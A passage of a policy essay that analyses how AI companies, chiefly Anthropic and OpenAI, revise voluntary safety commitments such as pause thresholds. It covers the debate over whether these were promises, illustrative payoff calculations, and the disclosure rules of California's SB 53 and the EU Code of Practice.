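Each country would be better off if both paused, provided that each could detect cheating in time to respond. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a cheating country could catch up. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to under six after two years, and the agreement can hold only until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to month 31.8. These dates depend on invented payoffs, but they suggest that better monitoring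 would strengthen conditional promises, such as those in Appendix A, more than better wording would.

### Was it a promise?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change before it had to break the old rule. But he objects that people had relied on that rule when deciding whether to support the company, and that the reversal makes future agreements harder for everyone. He thinks Anthropic should now describe its plans as intentions rather than commitments.

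The old policy had exceptions. According to GovAI, version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened the exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and make a serious case to the US government for regulation.

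Few people seem to have treated the policy as conditional. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, writes that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company. Mowshowitz quotes an earlier exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, told a critic that the conditions for pausing were very clear. Hubinger cited a promise to set the conditions for halting beyond ASL-3 by the time the company reached ASL-3. That appears to be the promise that version 2.1 of the policy dropped, less than two months before Anthropic activated ASL-3.

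Hubinger replied after the rewrite that he had said only that the lines were clear, not that they would never move. Habryka answered that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the condition whenever it likes. Habryka's argument is stronger, because a critic who asks when a company will stop wants to know what it will do.

Karnofsky's position has been more consistent. He wrote the Carnegie Endowment's paper on if-then commitments, which suggested that companies include an escape clause in case rivals were careless, and he says he never expected voluntary pauses. He hoped companies' policies would lead to regulation. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded that the company and many of its staff had made the early commitments sound far more ironclad than they should have, and called this poor judgement.

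GovAI's researchers disliked the rewrite at first but later viewed it more favorably. They compared three options for Anthropic: keeping the promise and falling behind, keeping it and using the exception, or openly dropping it. They thought using the exception would tempt Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding, and they preferred the third option. They still worry that admitting to unacceptable danger in a Risk Report would cause much less alarm than a pause, that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and that Anthropic mostly evaluates its own work.

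Chris Painter of METR fears a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. In principle, crossing a threshold used to set off that alarm.

Dropping the commitment didn't rule out a pause. In November 2026, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of that month. Amodei called the measures he announced that day voluntary and unilateral. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at a serious cost. It is too early to know whether this pause will meet those conditions.

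### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets the company lower its own requirements for a kind of danger if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

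Requiring OpenAI's safeguards to be stronger than the rival's is a weak condition by itself. If the rival's safeguards stop 50 percent of misuse attempts, OpenAI could weaken its own from stopping 95 percent to stopping 51 percent and still meet the condition. The condition on overall risk has to prevent that, and OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

Even so, OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's current policy. OpenAI can relax a requirement only if it has evidence that a rival has been careless, whereas Anthropic has to delay only if it has evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. When nobody knows what the rivals are doing, OpenAI's requirements stay in place and Anthropic's promises to delay don't apply.

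### When a rule should give way

A promise to pause will hold only if breaking it costs the company more than keeping it. If a pause would cost $10 billion and a broken promise would cost $1 billion in lost trust, a company that cares only about money will break the promise. Raising the cost of breaking it could hold the company to a mistaken rule, because the company wrote the rule before it knew much about the danger.

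Suppose pausing at a threshold has a 60 percent chance of being right, with a benefit of 10 units, and a 40 percent chance of being a mistake, with a loss of 6 units. A company that can't change its rule always pauses, for an average benefit of 3.6. A company that can change its rule averages 6 if it judges the evidence honestly and pauses only when it should, but 0 if it always finds a reason to continue. The flexible rule is therefore better only if the chance that the company will judge honestly is above 60 percent.

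If an outsider decides instead, and judges correctly 90 percent of the time in either case, the average is 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 6, or about 5.2. That is higher than the average under the fixed rule, and higher than the average under the company's own judgment unless the company is at least 86 percent likely to be honest. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit also gives the decision to someone other than the company, and their regulator never has a reason to abandon the rule.

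Karnofsky has a valid objection to rigid commitments. A company that commits to the wrong safeguard will waste effort on it, and its staff may satisfy the wording while ignoring the purpose. But most of the pressure he describes came from having the company decide whether its own model had crossed the threshold. Having an outside judge decide would relieve that pressure while keeping the threshold in place.

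### Learning or moving the line

Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, but they can ask four questions when it loosens a rule.

A revision to a threshold or pause commitment can be judged by whether the company stated the reason in advance, whether the change follows from new evidence about risk, whether the threshold was still out of reach, and whether someone who loses nothing from a pause approved it. If the company wrote beforehand that it would relax a safeguard once trials showed that novices failed even with the model's help, it has to produce those trials. Learning that a safeguard is expensive doesn't count as evidence about risk, because it doesn't make the model any safer. Timing matters because a company can judge a rule more fairly before it knows what it would lose by following the rule.

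| Question | Security standard, May 2025 | Pause commitment, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason stated in advance? | No. Anthropic explained the change when it made it | Partly. The old exception covered careless rivals, but Anthropic didn't claim that its conditions had been met |
| New evidence about risk? | No. It gave an argument about which thefts matter | Little. The new evidence concerned politics, unclear tests and the difficulty of safeguards |
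| Threshold out of reach? | No. The standard took effect eight days later | Not for the lower research threshold, though the higher ones were further off |
| Who approved it? | Anthropic's board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same |

The timing of the February rewrite deserves more attention than it got. On 10 February, Anthropic warned that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the lower research threshold. Crossing it would have required the company to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, so the warning can't have prompted it, but a company under no pressure could have made the change much earlier. The sabotage report published with the warning did include some of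 what the required case would have covered.

Both revisions look more like moving the limit than learning from experience. Either could still be an improvement, and the February change came with a long and unusually frank explanation. The October 2024 decision to test every six months instead of every three does better on these questions, because it followed a year of experience with rushed tests and Anthropic's models were still at ASL-2.

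### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow the framework it publishes and to review it at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million, far less than a long pause would cost.

Under the European Code of Practice, a company that updates its framework must add a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why it made the change. It must give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update. The company must also assess the framework's adequacy and its own compliance with it every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to doubt either. The Code requires the framework to be at least state of the art, which gives regulators some grounds to object to a weaker version,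 whereas California's law only requires the company to explain the change.

Neither set of rules would necessarily have applied to the dropped pause commitment. GovAI notes that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, and the company describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A developer that keeps its most demanding promises in a voluntary document may be able to withdraw them without having to justify the change to a regulator.
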